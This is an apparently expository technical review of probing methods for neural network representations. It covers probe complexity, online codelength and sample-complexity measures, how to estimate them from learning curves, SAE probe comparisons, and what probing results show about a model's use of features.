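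A full degree-2 probe on a 768-number vector has 296,065 coefficients for each label, so some further restriction is necessary. A limit on the number of coordinate products would depend on the choice of axes. For example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees turns the single product $x_1 x_2$ into $(u^2 - v^2)/2$, which has two terms. Lee and Kondor instead limit the rank, which is the number of products of two linear functions that the probe adds up. A linear change of coordinates turns each linear function into another linear function, so the probe still meets the rank limit. On a task about agreement between words, rank-1 probes with lower-degree terms scored 16.8 to 20.0 AUROC points higher than linear probes across several sizes of the language model Pythia.

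The result rules out less than it seems to. An MLP with a fixed number of hidden units is also stable, because its first layer can absorb any affine map. Only the definition of shallowness excludes such MLPs, because they do not form a linear space. Adding two of them can produce one with twice as many units. The low-rank probes that Lee and Kondor use are not a linear space either, for the same reason. The symmetry argument covers only the last layer, and models with the same outputs may differ in more complicated ways in earlier layers.

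Stability is still a useful test. Pareto probing measures the complexity of linear probes by the rank of $W$ and by its nuclear norm, and only the rank passes. If we multiply all the vectors by ten and divide $W$ by ten, the predictions stay the same but the nuclear norm falls to a tenth.

### Counting parameters

A probe can also be kept small to ensure that it doesn't solve the task itself. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reasoning as State Transition*, where probes predict the answer to a reasoning problem from a language model's last hidden state. They train a linear classifier, the embeddings of a few special tokens that mark the question, and a rank-4 update to the model's embedding layer, and freeze everything else. They argue that so few parameters cannot hold enough information to solve a sufficiently complex task, so high accuracy must come from the frozen network.

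The counting argument showing that random labels don't compress also applies to probes. If a probe's weights take up $b$ bits, the chance that at least one setting of them reproduces $N$ random yes/no labels is at most $2^{b-N}$.

This count doesn't show whether their probes could memorize the training labels. The main model, Qwen2.5-7B, has hidden states of 3,584 numbers, and a linear classifier of that size can typically fit about twice as many random yes/no labels, roughly 7,200. The logic puzzles have 20,000 training examples, but the mathematics task has 7,500 and the factual task 7,037. The trainable embeddings add more capacity.

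The test problems are also new, so the main danger is that the probe learns a rule rather than memorising answers. Such a rule can be short. In the earlier parity example, a 100-bit secret string determines the labels of all $2^{100}$ inputs.

Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran the probes on a randomly initialised model. On true/false puzzles about who lives in which house, the accuracy at the hardest level was 60.3% for the pretrained model and 52.2% for the random one, where guessing gives 50%. They conclude that the random model does no better than guessing, but this isn't true of one task. MuseD asks how two groups are related, given premises such as "All S are Q". In the version with four possible answers, accuracy in percent was:

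| Difficulty | Guessing | Random model | Pretrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 25 | 57.2 | 100 |
| Medium | 25 | 55.0 | 100 |
| High | 25 | 35.3 | 89.1 |

The wording of the premises may reveal the answer. At the two easier levels every premise is necessary, so a "not" among them suggests a negative conclusion, and "there exists" suggests a conclusion about some members rather than all. A probe could use these words without following the chain of reasoning. At the high level, irrelevant premises make these words less informative, and the random model's accuracy drops accordingly. Some of the pretrained model's perfect score could come from the same shortcut.

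### When data cost and complexity come apart

Of these methods, only model evidence penalizes a probe for needing more labels to learn. Pareto probing measures complexity at a single dataset size. The architectural principle and coordinate stability only specify a probe family, so like V-information, they don't account for the number of labels. The capacity argument compares complexity with the number of labels but doesn't measure how fast the probe learns.

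Where the earlier approximation for logistic regression holds, the penalty for learning from limited data is proportional to the number of weights. For other learners, the number of weights can be a poor guide to this penalty. The largest of Voita and Titov's probes on ELMo had roughly forty times as many weights as the smallest, but the two had nearly the same online codelength for the real tags at layer 1.

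A simple probe can still need many labels to train. For the vector with one useful coordinate and 999 useless ones, the best linear probe has rank 1 and a single large weight. Yet ordinary logistic regression needs a hundred times as many labels to get close to that probe as it does with only nine useless coordinates, even though the frontier of the best possible probes would be the same in both cases.

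Changing the coordinates can change how much data a probe needs, even when the family stays the same. If we divide the useful coordinate by 100, a linear probe can multiply its weight by 100, from 2.2 to 220, so the V-information doesn't change. But if the prior on the weights has a standard deviation of 10, the penalty on this weight rises from 0.02 nats to about 240 nats for the whole dataset. With a few hundred labels, a Bayesian probe would keep the weight small and predict badly. Tuning one prior width for the whole layer, as Immer and colleagues do in most of their experiments, would help only partly, because a prior wide enough for the useful weight would also let the 999 useless weights fit noise. Even with a coordinate-stable family, the evidence and the codelength are coordinate-stable only if the prior or the training procedure changes along with the coordinates.

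## Estimating the measures from one learning curve

A researcher who measures a probe's learning curve once can compute loss reduction, online codelength, sample complexity and SDL from it. With enough labels, the curve also gives an estimate of V-information. Variational codelength and the Laplace approximation to model evidence need separate calculations.

### Measuring the curve

1. Run the network on the text once, store the vectors and set aside a test set. Remove test texts that also occur in the training data, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does in its probing experiments.
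2. Shuffle the remaining examples and take the first 100, 200, 400 and so on, so that each training set contains the previous one. Use the same sets for every representation.
3. At each size, choose the probe's settings using only the training labels, then train the probe.
4. Record its cross-entropy on the test set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new shuffles and new initial weights, and average the losses at each size.
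6. Calculate the measures from the averages.

Whitney and colleagues also rescale each representation to zero mean and unit variance, so that differences in scale do not affect how fast a probe learns. The procedure takes little compute because it trains only small probes. Computing their part-of-speech curves for ELMo took about an hour on one GPU.

Step 3 is difficult with few labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses a different validation method depending on the number of labels. With more than 128 labels, it holds out a fifth for validation; with 13 to 128, it uses six-fold cross-validation; and with 4 to 12, it holds out two labels at a time. With two or three labels, it can only pick the settings that fit the training data best, which is close to an arbitrary choice. Any step that uses the labels also has to happen inside the folds. *Massive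 Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* repeats its feature selection for every fold, because otherwise the held-out labels would influence which features the probe sees.

Using the same training sets for every representation makes comparisons more precise. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) subtracts the baseline's accuracy within each random seed before averaging, which cancels out any gain that both methods get from a lucky sample.

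Suppose the training sizes are $n_1 < n_2 < \dots < n_S$, the average test losses are $L_1, \dots, L_S$ in bits, and there are $K$ possible labels. The online codelength for $n_S$ labels is then approximately

$$n_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1} (n_{s+1} - n_s)\, L_s.$$

The sum omits the last loss, $L_S$, because the probe that trained on all the labels has none left to encode. For SDL, we subtract $\varepsilon$ from $\log_2 K$ and from every loss, and replace negative results with zero.

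### A worked example

Suppose two labels are equally common, and probes on representations A and B have these test losses in bits:

| Training labels | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The label entropy is 1 bit, and the first 100 labels cost 1 bit each. With B, the next 900 cost 0.90 bits each and the following 9,000 cost 0.50, so 10,000 labels take $100 + 810 + 4{,}500 = 5{,}410$ bits. If Alice sends another 90,000 labels with the last probe, they add 9,000 bits. The remaining values follow in the same way:

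| Measure | A | B | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss reduction, 1,000 labels | 0.60 | 0.50 | How much does the representation help a probe trained on 1,000 labels? |
| Loss reduction, 10,000 labels | 0.60 | 0.90 | How much does it help after 10,000? |
| Codelength, 10,000 labels | 4,150 | 5,410 | How many bits do 10,000 labels take, including the cost of learning? |
| Codelength, 100,000 labels | 40,150 | 14,410 | How many bits do 100,000 take? |
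| SDL, ε = 0.5 | 50 | 410 | How much loss above 0.5 bits per label adds up before the probe reaches 0.5? |
| SDL, ε = 0.2 | unbounded | 3,410 | How much loss above 0.2 adds up before it reaches 0.2? |

After 10,000 labels, B's probe predicts much better, but A still has the shorter code, because B's code includes thousands of labels that its probe encoded while it still predicted poorly. B's code becomes shorter than A's at 14,200 labels. Someone who wants to label 10,000 examples and then use the probe should compare loss reductions and choose B. With a budget of 1,000 labels, A is better.

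A's SDL at a tolerance of 0.2 is unbounded only if its loss stays at 0.40 forever. From the first 10,000 labels, we can conclude only that it is more than 2,150 bits. This lower bound is less than B's 3,410 bits, so ranking the two by these numbers would mistakenly put A first.

The codelengths also depend on the wide gaps between training sizes. Suppose that between the measured sizes each doubling of the labels lowers the loss by the same amount, and that Alice and Bob retrain at every doubling. The code for 10,000 labels then takes about 4,110 bits with A and 3,300 with B, so B's code is shorter. B's SDL at a tolerance of 0.2 falls from 3,410 to about 1,380 bits. The values in the table are correct for a code that retrains after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 labels, but they greatly overstate the area under B's curve because its loss falls steeply between those sizes. Increasing the training size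 by a factor of two or less at each step avoids most of this error.

### How many labels does a comparison need?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, estimate how large a probing dataset must be to distinguish two configurations, such as the same probe on two networks. The researcher first runs both configurations on a small pilot dataset and measures the difference in accuracy, $\Delta$. If each trained probe is within $\Delta/2$ of the best accuracy its family can reach, the two should keep their order. A standard bound from learning theory says how many training labels this takes. For a probe with $|\mathcal F|$ possible settings and an allowed failure probability $\delta$, solving the bound for $N$ gives

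$$N = \frac{8 \ln(2|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{\Delta^2}.$$

With $\delta$ set to $10^{-8}$, a linear probe on BERT's 768-dimensional vectors needs about $384/\Delta^2$ training labels for a difference of $\Delta$. That is 38,400 labels for a difference of ten percentage points and 3.84 million for one point.

They check these recommendations with a power analysis. McNemar's test compares two probes on the same test examples, using only the examples that exactly one of them gets right. If $b$ is the number that only the first probe gets right and $c$ the number that only the second does, the statistic is

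$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}.$$

With $b = 60$ and $c = 40$, the statistic is 4.0, just above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The power is the share of repeated samples of the test data in which the difference is significant, and Zhu and colleagues aim for at least 0.8. The table shows three of their comparisons. "Damaged" BERT is a copy they trained for 200 steps on scrambled text, and GloVe is an embedding that ignores context. The ranges come from pilots of different sizes.

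| Comparison | Task | Difference in pilots | Recommended training labels | Size with enough power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT and damaged BERT | Are two words swapped? | 0.088–0.149 | 17,331–49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and GloVe | Past or present tense? | 0.009–0.049 | 158,315–4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear and MLP probes on BERT | Are two words swapped? | 0.007–0.022 | 801,472–7,757,460 | not reached at 65,536 |

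Whenever the configurations really differed, the recommended size had enough power. This test is easy to pass, because the recommendations in the first two rows were all more than nine times the size that had enough power. The recommendations are also unstable, because they depend on the square of the pilot difference. One pilot for BERT and GloVe showed, by chance, a difference of only 0.0091, which raised the recommendation to 4.6 million labels. In the last row, Zhu and colleagues conclude that there may be no difference to find, in which case collecting more data would be pointless.

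The bound also fails as a guarantee because its calculation undercounts the probe's possible settings. A probe with 769 weights of 32 bits each has $(2^{32})^{769}$ possible settings, but the calculation uses $2^{32} \times 769$. With the correct count, a recommendation of 22,263 labels becomes about 7.9 million. The formula is better treated as a rule of thumb that halving the difference quadruples the labels needed.

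The power analysis is more useful, but it concerns the number of test labels. The training sizes in the last column are four times the test sizes only because Zhu and colleagues split their data that way. McNemar's test treats the two trained probes as fixed, so the training still has to be repeated on different samples.

For cross-entropy, a similar calculation uses the difference between the two probes' losses on each test example. If these differences have standard deviation $\sigma$ and true mean $\Delta$, detecting a nonzero mean with power 0.8 at the 5% level requires about $7.85\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ independent test examples. With $\sigma = 0.5$ bits and $\Delta = 0.02$ bits, that is about 4,900 examples.

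### Errors that can change the result

**Words from the same sentence.** Most formulas for sampling error assume independent examples, but words from one sentence share a topic, a style and often a grammatical construction. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, count the Marathi treebank as about 3,000 training examples because it has that many training words. If sentences have $m$ words and the losses of two words in the same sentence have correlation $\rho$, then $N$ test words are worth only

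$$\frac{N}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones when we estimate the average loss. With 24 words per sentence, as in the ELMo experiments, even a correlation of 0.05 reduces the effective number by more than half.

The training sets have the same problem. A set of 480 words could be 20 complete sentences or one word from each of 480 sentences, and the second set covers many more contexts. Researchers should therefore shuffle and split by sentence, or by document if the documents are repetitive, and report the number of sentences along with the number of words. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (2026) makes a related claim about synthetic training data in its title.

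**Poor calibration.** A probe is calibrated if, for example, the predictions it gives a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Suppose a probe for two equally common labels is correct 90% of the time but always gives its prediction a probability of 0.999. Its cross-entropy is 0.998 bits, so it seems to extract almost nothing. If it made the same predictions with a probability of 0.9, its cross-entropy would be 0.469 bits.

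A common remedy is to divide the probe's scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities, choosing the constant that gives the lowest validation loss. This doesn't change the probe's guesses. The validation labels should count towards $N$, since the probe has learned from them too. The audit of routing probes found that it also helps to choose when to stop training by validation loss rather than accuracy.

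**Regularisation tuned at one size.** Probes usually train with a penalty on large weights, and the best strength depends on $N$. A penalty tuned on the full dataset is often too weak for 100 labels, so the probe overfits, most of all on long vectors, and the start of the curve is too high. A penalty tuned on 100 labels can be too strong for 100,000. If the software averages the loss over examples, as much neural-network code does, the penalty matters just as much when $N$ grows, and the curve levels off above the best loss the probe could reach. This could explain A's flat curve in the example. If the software adds up the losses instead, the penalty matters less as $N$ grows.

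*Beyond Token Scale* uses the same probe settings at every training-set size. This makes the effect of adding labels easy to see, but the settings may not suit every size. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten settings for each kind of probe at each size.

**Curves that have not flattened.** The loss reduction at the largest training size estimates V-information only if more labels would not lower the loss further. B's loss falls by 0.4 bits with every tenfold increase in labels. This can't continue, because another tenfold increase would bring the loss to −0.3 bits, and loss can't be negative. But the three points don't show where the loss will level off. Apart from sampling error, we know only that B's V-information is between 0.90 and 1 bit.

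A flat stretch doesn't prove that the loss has stopped falling either, because it can drop later, as in the parity example. For A, we can safely say that its V-information is at least 0.60 bits and that a tenfold increase in labels did not change the loss.

### Large language models with few labels

An accessible representation should help most when labels are scarce. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a separate network that converts a language model's internal vector into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are nonzero. Researchers train it to reconstruct the original vector from those few, hoping that each latent will correspond to one concept. If they do, a probe only has to find the right latents, which should take fewer labels than finding a direction in the original vector space. The latents are computed from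 the vector and add no information, so any advantage would have to come from easier extraction.

The experiment used 113 yes/no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. The vectors came from one layer of the language model Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes were logistic regressions on the 16 or 128 latents whose averages differed most between the two classes. The baselines were five kinds of probe on the original vectors, including logistic regression and MLPs. The training sets came in 20 sizes, from 2 to 1,024 labels.

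To compare SAE probes with the baselines, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a researcher who trains every available probe and keeps the one with the best validation AUROC. They recorded that probe's test AUROC, first with only the baselines available and then with the SAE probes added. Adding the SAE probes did not meaningfully improve the average test AUROC at any training size. With up to 1,024 labels and balanced classes, they chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average fell slightly. They also found no advantage with few labels on Llama-3.1-8B.

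At the smallest sizes the procedure chose SAE probes most of the time, but only because most methods had a perfect validation score with so few labels, and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. Validation therefore had almost no influence on which SAE probe was compared with the baseline at those sizes. The researchers also acknowledge that they used test scores to help decide which SAEs and how many latents to use. This would have favoured the SAE probes, so it makes the negative result more convincing.

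In a related test on 60 tasks, the strength of the baseline greatly affected how often SAE probes won. SAE probes that could use the highest value of each latent over all tokens won on 19.6% of the tasks against a baseline that saw only the last token. This fell to 8.7% after Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that also used all the tokens.

We cannot compute a codelength or an SDL from their scores, because AUROC depends only on how the probe orders the examples. Two probes with the same AUROC can have very different cross-entropies, so SAE latents could still lower the loss with few labels without improving the ordering. Their results do rule out a large and general advantage in AUROC for the SAEs they tested.

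*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that a version of this test, with all 113 datasets, is now part of SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs. Later work also suggests one reason SAE probes lag behind. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial vectors built from known features, so the correct answers are certain. Logistic regression on the vectors detected the features with an average F1, a score that combines missed features and false alarms, of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. These probes trained on a very large number of examples, so the gap points to errors or lost information in the latents, not to slow learning. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) also notes that an SAE loses some information when it keeps only 64 latents and sets the rest to zero. A representation that loses information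 could still be better with few labels, as the autoencoder was on handwritten digits.

To answer that question, *Beyond Token Scale* compares SAE features using 1 to 256 labels per class. It summarises each accuracy curve by the area under it, with the number of labels on a logarithmic axis, so going from 1 label to 2 counts as much as going from 128 to 256.

For rare properties, the total number of labels can be misleading. A dataset of 1,000 conversations might contain only five in which a user asks for something dangerous, and a probe can learn little about such requests from the other 995. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear, SAE and attention probes with a probe that has no weights to train, which averages the vectors in each class and checks which average is closer in direction to a new vector. When one class is this rare, the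 learning curve should show the number of positive examples as well as $N$, because a probe may learn much more from one dataset than from another of the same size.

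## What easy extraction shows about the model

A short codelength for parts of speech may lead a researcher to conclude that a probe can predict the tags from the representation, that it needs few labels to learn them, or that the network relies on them. These claims need different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A probe can predict $Y$ from $R$ | A held-out loss below the label entropy |
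| A probe can learn $Y$ from $R$ with little data | A learning curve for a stated kind of probe, next to the curve for a baseline or an untrained network |
| The network relies on $Y$ | A change in the network's output after an intervention that alters $Y$ in $R$ and as little else as possible |

For a left-to-right transformer, the exact vectors determine the text so far, so we often know before training any probe that some function predicts $Y$ from $R$. A probing result also shows that a particular kind of probe can predict $Y$, and a learning curve shows how many labels it needs.

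### A new probe and a trained layer

The main objection to using codelength, SDL and sample complexity as evidence about a network is that a probe has to learn from labels, while the network's next layer already has trained weights. In the story of Alice and Bob, the next layer is a receiver that already has the decoder, so it doesn't have to learn one as Bob does.

A new logistic probe needs about 50,000 labels to get within 0.01 nats of its best loss on the vector with one useful coordinate and 999 noisy ones. But if the next layer's trained weights are 2.2 on the useful coordinate and zero on the others, that layer makes the best possible prediction without any labels.

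The xor example is more extreme. A linear probe extracts nothing about $Y$ from $B = (Y \text{ xor } K, K)$, with any number of labels. But a layer with two ordinary hidden units, each of which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, can compute

$$Y = \max(0,\, b_1 - b_2) + \max(0,\, b_2 - b_1).$$

If training has already given the layer these weights, the layer recovers the full bit. Conversely, a linear probe learns $Y$ from $A = (Y, K)$ after a few labels, but $Y$ has no effect on what the next layer computes if that layer's weights on the first coordinate are zero.

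For a linear layer, we can write down what the probe misses. Suppose the property varies along a direction $v$ of length 1, and the next layer computes $w^\top r$. Removing the property gives the vector $r' = r - (v^\top r)\,v$, which changes the layer's result by

$$w^\top r - w^\top r' = (v^\top r)(w^\top v).$$

The factor $v^\top r$ is the part of the vector that a probe can use to predict the label. The factor $w^\top v$ is the next layer's sensitivity to that direction, and it isn't in the probe's training data. Two networks with identical vectors at this layer produce identical probe learning curves, even if $w^\top v$ is large in one and zero in the other. The architectural bottleneck principle doesn't solve this problem, because it gives the probe the same form as the next component but not the same weights.

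The later layers also had to learn from these vectors during pretraining, but this is only a weak reason to treat easy extraction as evidence about the model. Those layers learned from far more text than any probing dataset contains, the vectors were changing at the same time, and the training task did not directly reward predicting tags.

### Fine-tuning as new learning

Networks often continue to learn after pretraining. In fine-tuning, developers train the network further on labelled examples of a new task, and how easily a property can be extracted could affect whether the network comes to rely on it.

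*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from a known failure of BERT. After fine-tuning on MNLI, BERT wrongly judges that "the lawyer followed the judge" implies "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences contain the same words. Relying on this overlap gave the right answer for 90% of the training examples that had it. Yet probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy, so the vectors contained the information needed for a better rule.

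Lovering and colleagues hypothesize that two things determine which feature a fine-tuned network adopts: how easy each feature is to extract, and how much evidence the training data contain against the spurious feature. In their experiments, a target feature always determines the label. A spurious feature usually occurs with the target, but some training examples contain the spurious feature alone. The share of these counterexamples is the evidence against it. They measure ease of extraction by the online codelength for detecting each feature, and divide the spurious feature's codelength by the target's. A ratio above 1 means the target is easier to extract.

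They first trained a small LSTM on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers, where the spurious feature was the presence of the number 2. When the target was the presence of the number 1, the codelength was 0.29 kbits, and counterexamples making up 0.1% of the data were enough for the LSTM to make no errors. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the codelength was 398 kbits, nearly twice that of the uniform code, because classifiers trained on the early blocks overfitted. In this case, the LSTM kept relying on the spurious feature even when a large share of the data contradicted it.

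In the main experiment, the models had to classify template-generated English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. In one of the 20 pairs of features, the target was subject-verb agreement, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. Changing "wound" to "wounds" leaves only the spurious one. The initial training set had 2,000 sentences, half with both features and half with neither, and the share of counterexamples ranged from 0 to 50%.

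The table gives rank correlations, across the feature pairs, between codelengths and the fine-tuned model's test F-score averaged over all shares of counterexamples. T5 is another pretrained language model, and the last row is for an LSTM that starts from GloVe word vectors.

| Model | Target codelength | Spurious codelength | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
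| RoBERTa | −0.26 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| LSTM with GloVe | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

The four pretrained models relied more on the target feature after fine-tuning when it was easier to extract than the spurious feature. When the target was much easier to extract, the models learned the right rule even if the two features always occurred together in training. Comparing the two features' codelengths usually predicts a model's behaviour better than either alone, but for T5 the target's codelength alone is the best predictor.

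Another version of the paper uses a different outcome, the smallest share of counterexamples at which the F-score exceeds 0.99. Lovering and colleagues report that the correlation between this share and the ratio is −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, meaning that easier targets tend to need fewer counterexamples. The correlation for the GloVe network is −0.58 instead of close to zero, so the result for the pretrained models is more robust than the contrast with GloVe.

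### How far the fine-tuning result reaches

Lovering and colleagues calculated their codelengths by training all of the network's weights to detect a feature. They compared how quickly the network learned with how the same network behaves after fine-tuning on similar sentences. It is therefore less surprising that the codelengths predict this behavior than it would be if they came from a probe on frozen vectors. Codelengths from frozen vectors might predict it too, but the researchers didn't test this.

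The experiment is also weak evidence for preferring codelength to simpler measures, because a measure based on validation loss gave similar overall trends. The 20 feature pairs are variations on three grammatical phenomena. Each pair has one target feature and one spurious feature, whereas real data may contain many spurious features. Lovering and colleagues note that they haven't shown that ease of extraction causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by first training a model on another task that makes a feature easier to extract.

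*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) distinguishes representing a feature from preferring to use it. RoBERTa was fine-tuned on data that fit a linguistic rule and a surface rule equally well, after tests showed that it represented both features. It learned linguistic features early in pretraining but needed much more pretraining data before it preferred them to surface features. Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis would explain the delay if linguistic features kept getting easier to extract after probes could first detect them.

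Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, repeated the test with reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its outputs instead of giving it labels. They modified film reviews and trained GPT-2 to continue them with positive or negative text. In one task, each review began with a rating, and GPT-2 earned a reward for positive text if the rating was above 6 out of 10 and for negative text otherwise. The spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

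When the target and spurious features always occurred together in training, GPT-2 earned more reward on prompts with only one of them if the target was relatively easy to extract. GPT-2 also needed more counterexamples when the target was harder to extract. In three tasks of increasing difficulty, it needed 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples to do well on prompts with only the spurious feature.

On prompts with only the target, more counterexamples clearly helped in the rating task, but in most of the other tasks GPT-2 didn't learn to respond to the target. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs in which GPT-2 did badly on prompts with neither feature. Their results support the hypothesis for a second training method, again with artificial features and one spurious feature at a time.

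### Properties that training did not require

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on subsets of MNLI that gave them no reason to represent a particular property. For tense, they kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which the main verbs of both sentences were in the past tense, so tense could not help to decide whether one sentence followed from the other. They did the same for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and the object, and compared each network with one trained on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs.

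They then trained probes for these properties on a separate set of sentences. The words that carried the property in the test sentences did not carry it in the probes' training data, so memorising words could not explain the results. The table shows probe accuracy in percent for a network that reads each sentence in both directions and averages its states. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, ordinary data | Pretrained word vectors, property constant | Random word vectors, ordinary data | Random word vectors, property constant |
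|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Holding the property constant barely changed probe accuracy. Starting from random word vectors lowered it by 10 to 20 points, so much of what the probes found came from the pretrained word vectors and not from training on MNLI. Even with random word vectors, the probes did better than guessing.

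These are accuracies at a single training size. A property might still be harder for a probe to learn from a network whose task doesn't require it, and a learning curve could show this. The experiment also doesn't show that tense has no effect on these networks' answers. Training on past-tense pairs doesn't require a network to use tense, but it doesn't train the network to ignore tense in new sentences either.

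In a second experiment, the networks classified pairs of strings by whether both began with the same letter, either a or b. Ravichander and colleagues inserted the letter c at random into half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but probes detected it well above chance. Increasing the network's hidden state from 10 to 600 units hardly changed its accuracy on the task but made c easier for the probes to detect.

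### Available to a probe but missing from the answer

In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026) study cases where a model answers wrongly even though a probe can find the right answer in its hidden state. Each prompt assigns different words to two keys, with filler text after each, and then asks for the first key's word. There are about 50 candidate words, so random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

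With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B chose a wrong candidate word in about 410 of 800 trials. Karim and colleagues trained a linear probe on the final-layer vectors from these failures, and it recovered the right word 74% of the time. The probe had at most about eight training examples per candidate, so the answer was easy to extract.

This is the fixed-weights objection in a real network. Apart from a rescaling step, the model computes its output by multiplying the final-layer vector that the probe reads by a fixed matrix. The newly trained linear probe gets the right answer from vectors on which the model's own linear map fails every time. But its accuracy was only 39% with 512 tokens of filler, and between 12% and 35% on a task that assigns several words to one key and asks for the first.

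Karim and colleagues describe the gap with two quantities, the available information $I(R;Y)$ and the used information $I(\hat Y;Y)$, where $Y$ is the right word, $R$ is the hidden state and $\hat Y$ is the model's choice among the candidates. The exact hidden state of such a model determines its prompt, and the prompt determines the right word. Ignoring rounding, the available information is therefore always at its maximum, about 3.9 nats for 50 equally likely words. This means it does not decline with distance, contrary to what Karim and colleagues say, but the V-information for a linear probe can.

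Their estimate of the used information has a different problem. They calculate that a model picking the right candidate in 25.5% of trials uses at least 0.45 nats, but a lower bound can't show that the true value is small. For example, a model that consistently answers "banana" for "apple" and "apple" for "banana" is always wrong on those words, but its answers still reveal which word was right. The comparison between the probe's answers and the model's doesn't depend on either quantity, so neither problem affects it.

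Karim and colleagues also copied internal activations from successful runs into failing ones. Late attention layers tended to restore the right answer and late MLP layers tended to corrupt it, which suggests where the model goes wrong. All these tasks are synthetic, and they don't claim that the same mechanism explains errors on ordinary documents.

Whether information is missing from the output also depends on how much of the output we examine. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a blue sphere. Linear probes on the hidden states predicted nearly every detail of the pictures, including the colours of background objects.

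A language model also produces a score, or logit, for every possible next token. From only the logits for "yes" and "no", probes mainly recovered properties that can change the answer, such as how much noise the researchers had added to the picture. With more logits, the probes could also predict the sphere's size and material, which the question didn't mention, and to some extent details of other objects. A property can therefore affect the logits of other tokens without changing the one-word answer. A claim that a model uses or ignores a property should specify which output it refers to.

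### Removing or adding a property

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar and colleagues (2021) directly test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the network's vectors and measuring how the network's behaviour changes.

This test and a probe can give different results. If the next layer is linear, removing the direction $v$ has no effect on it when $w^\top v$ is zero, however well a probe predicts the property from $v^\top r$. Removing one direction also isn't always enough to show whether the network uses the property, because the vector may contain two copies of it. If the network uses only the second, removing the first changes nothing. Researchers can repeat the removal until new probes of the chosen kind fail, although a more powerful probe might still succeed.

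Removing a property can also remove others that occur with it. German nouns begin with a capital letter, so removing the directions that distinguish nouns may also remove information about capitalisation. A change in the network's output could then come from losing either property. Removing the same number of random directions shows how much damage a removal of that size causes in general, but it doesn't separate the effects of two properties that occur together.

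Ravichander and colleagues tried to suppress properties during training instead, by penalising the network when a second classifier could predict them. They didn't succeed completely. They argue that if a network keeps its accuracy after successful suppression, the task doesn't require the property, but that a loss of accuracy doesn't prove the task requires it. Even successful suppression with no loss of accuracy would show only that a retrained network can do the task without the property, since the original network might still have used it.

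Researchers can also steer a model by adding a direction to the vectors. Barez and colleagues recommend steering as a causal test for probes, whose weight vectors can serve as the direction. Researchers can also get a direction by subtracting the average vector of one group of prompts from that of another. For example, the difference between the average vectors for prompts that a model refuses and prompts that it answers gives a direction that can strongly affect how often it refuses.

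A consistent effect of this kind is evidence that the direction influences the output. But Barez and colleagues warn that steering may change several features at once or produce the behaviour through an unintended pathway, and that a direction found on one dataset may not work on another. Steering also shows only that changing the vector can alter the output, not that the network normally produces its output that way.

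### What common conclusions should say

For ELMo, the evidence supports the claim that a probe with two hidden layers encodes these part-of-speech labels in fewer bits from layer 1 than from layer 2. So the tags are easier for that kind of probe to learn from layer 1. This doesn't show that later layers use the tags, or that layer 1 computes them, since some of the information comes from the word vectors below it. It also doesn't show that layer 1 encodes syntax in general, because parts of speech are only one aspect of syntax and another property may rank the layers differently.

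If a probe trained on a given number of labels has a lower held-out loss on a larger model's vectors, that result applies to that probe and that number of labels, and doesn't establish that the larger model knows more. A larger model usually has longer vectors, which can help a probe with many labels but make it overfit with few. Ravichander and colleagues' letter experiment shows that a larger hidden state can also preserve more irrelevant detail without improving the network's performance. Comparing the probe's results on untrained copies of both models would show how much of the difference comes from size alone. If "knows" means that the model can apply the information, we have to test its answers.

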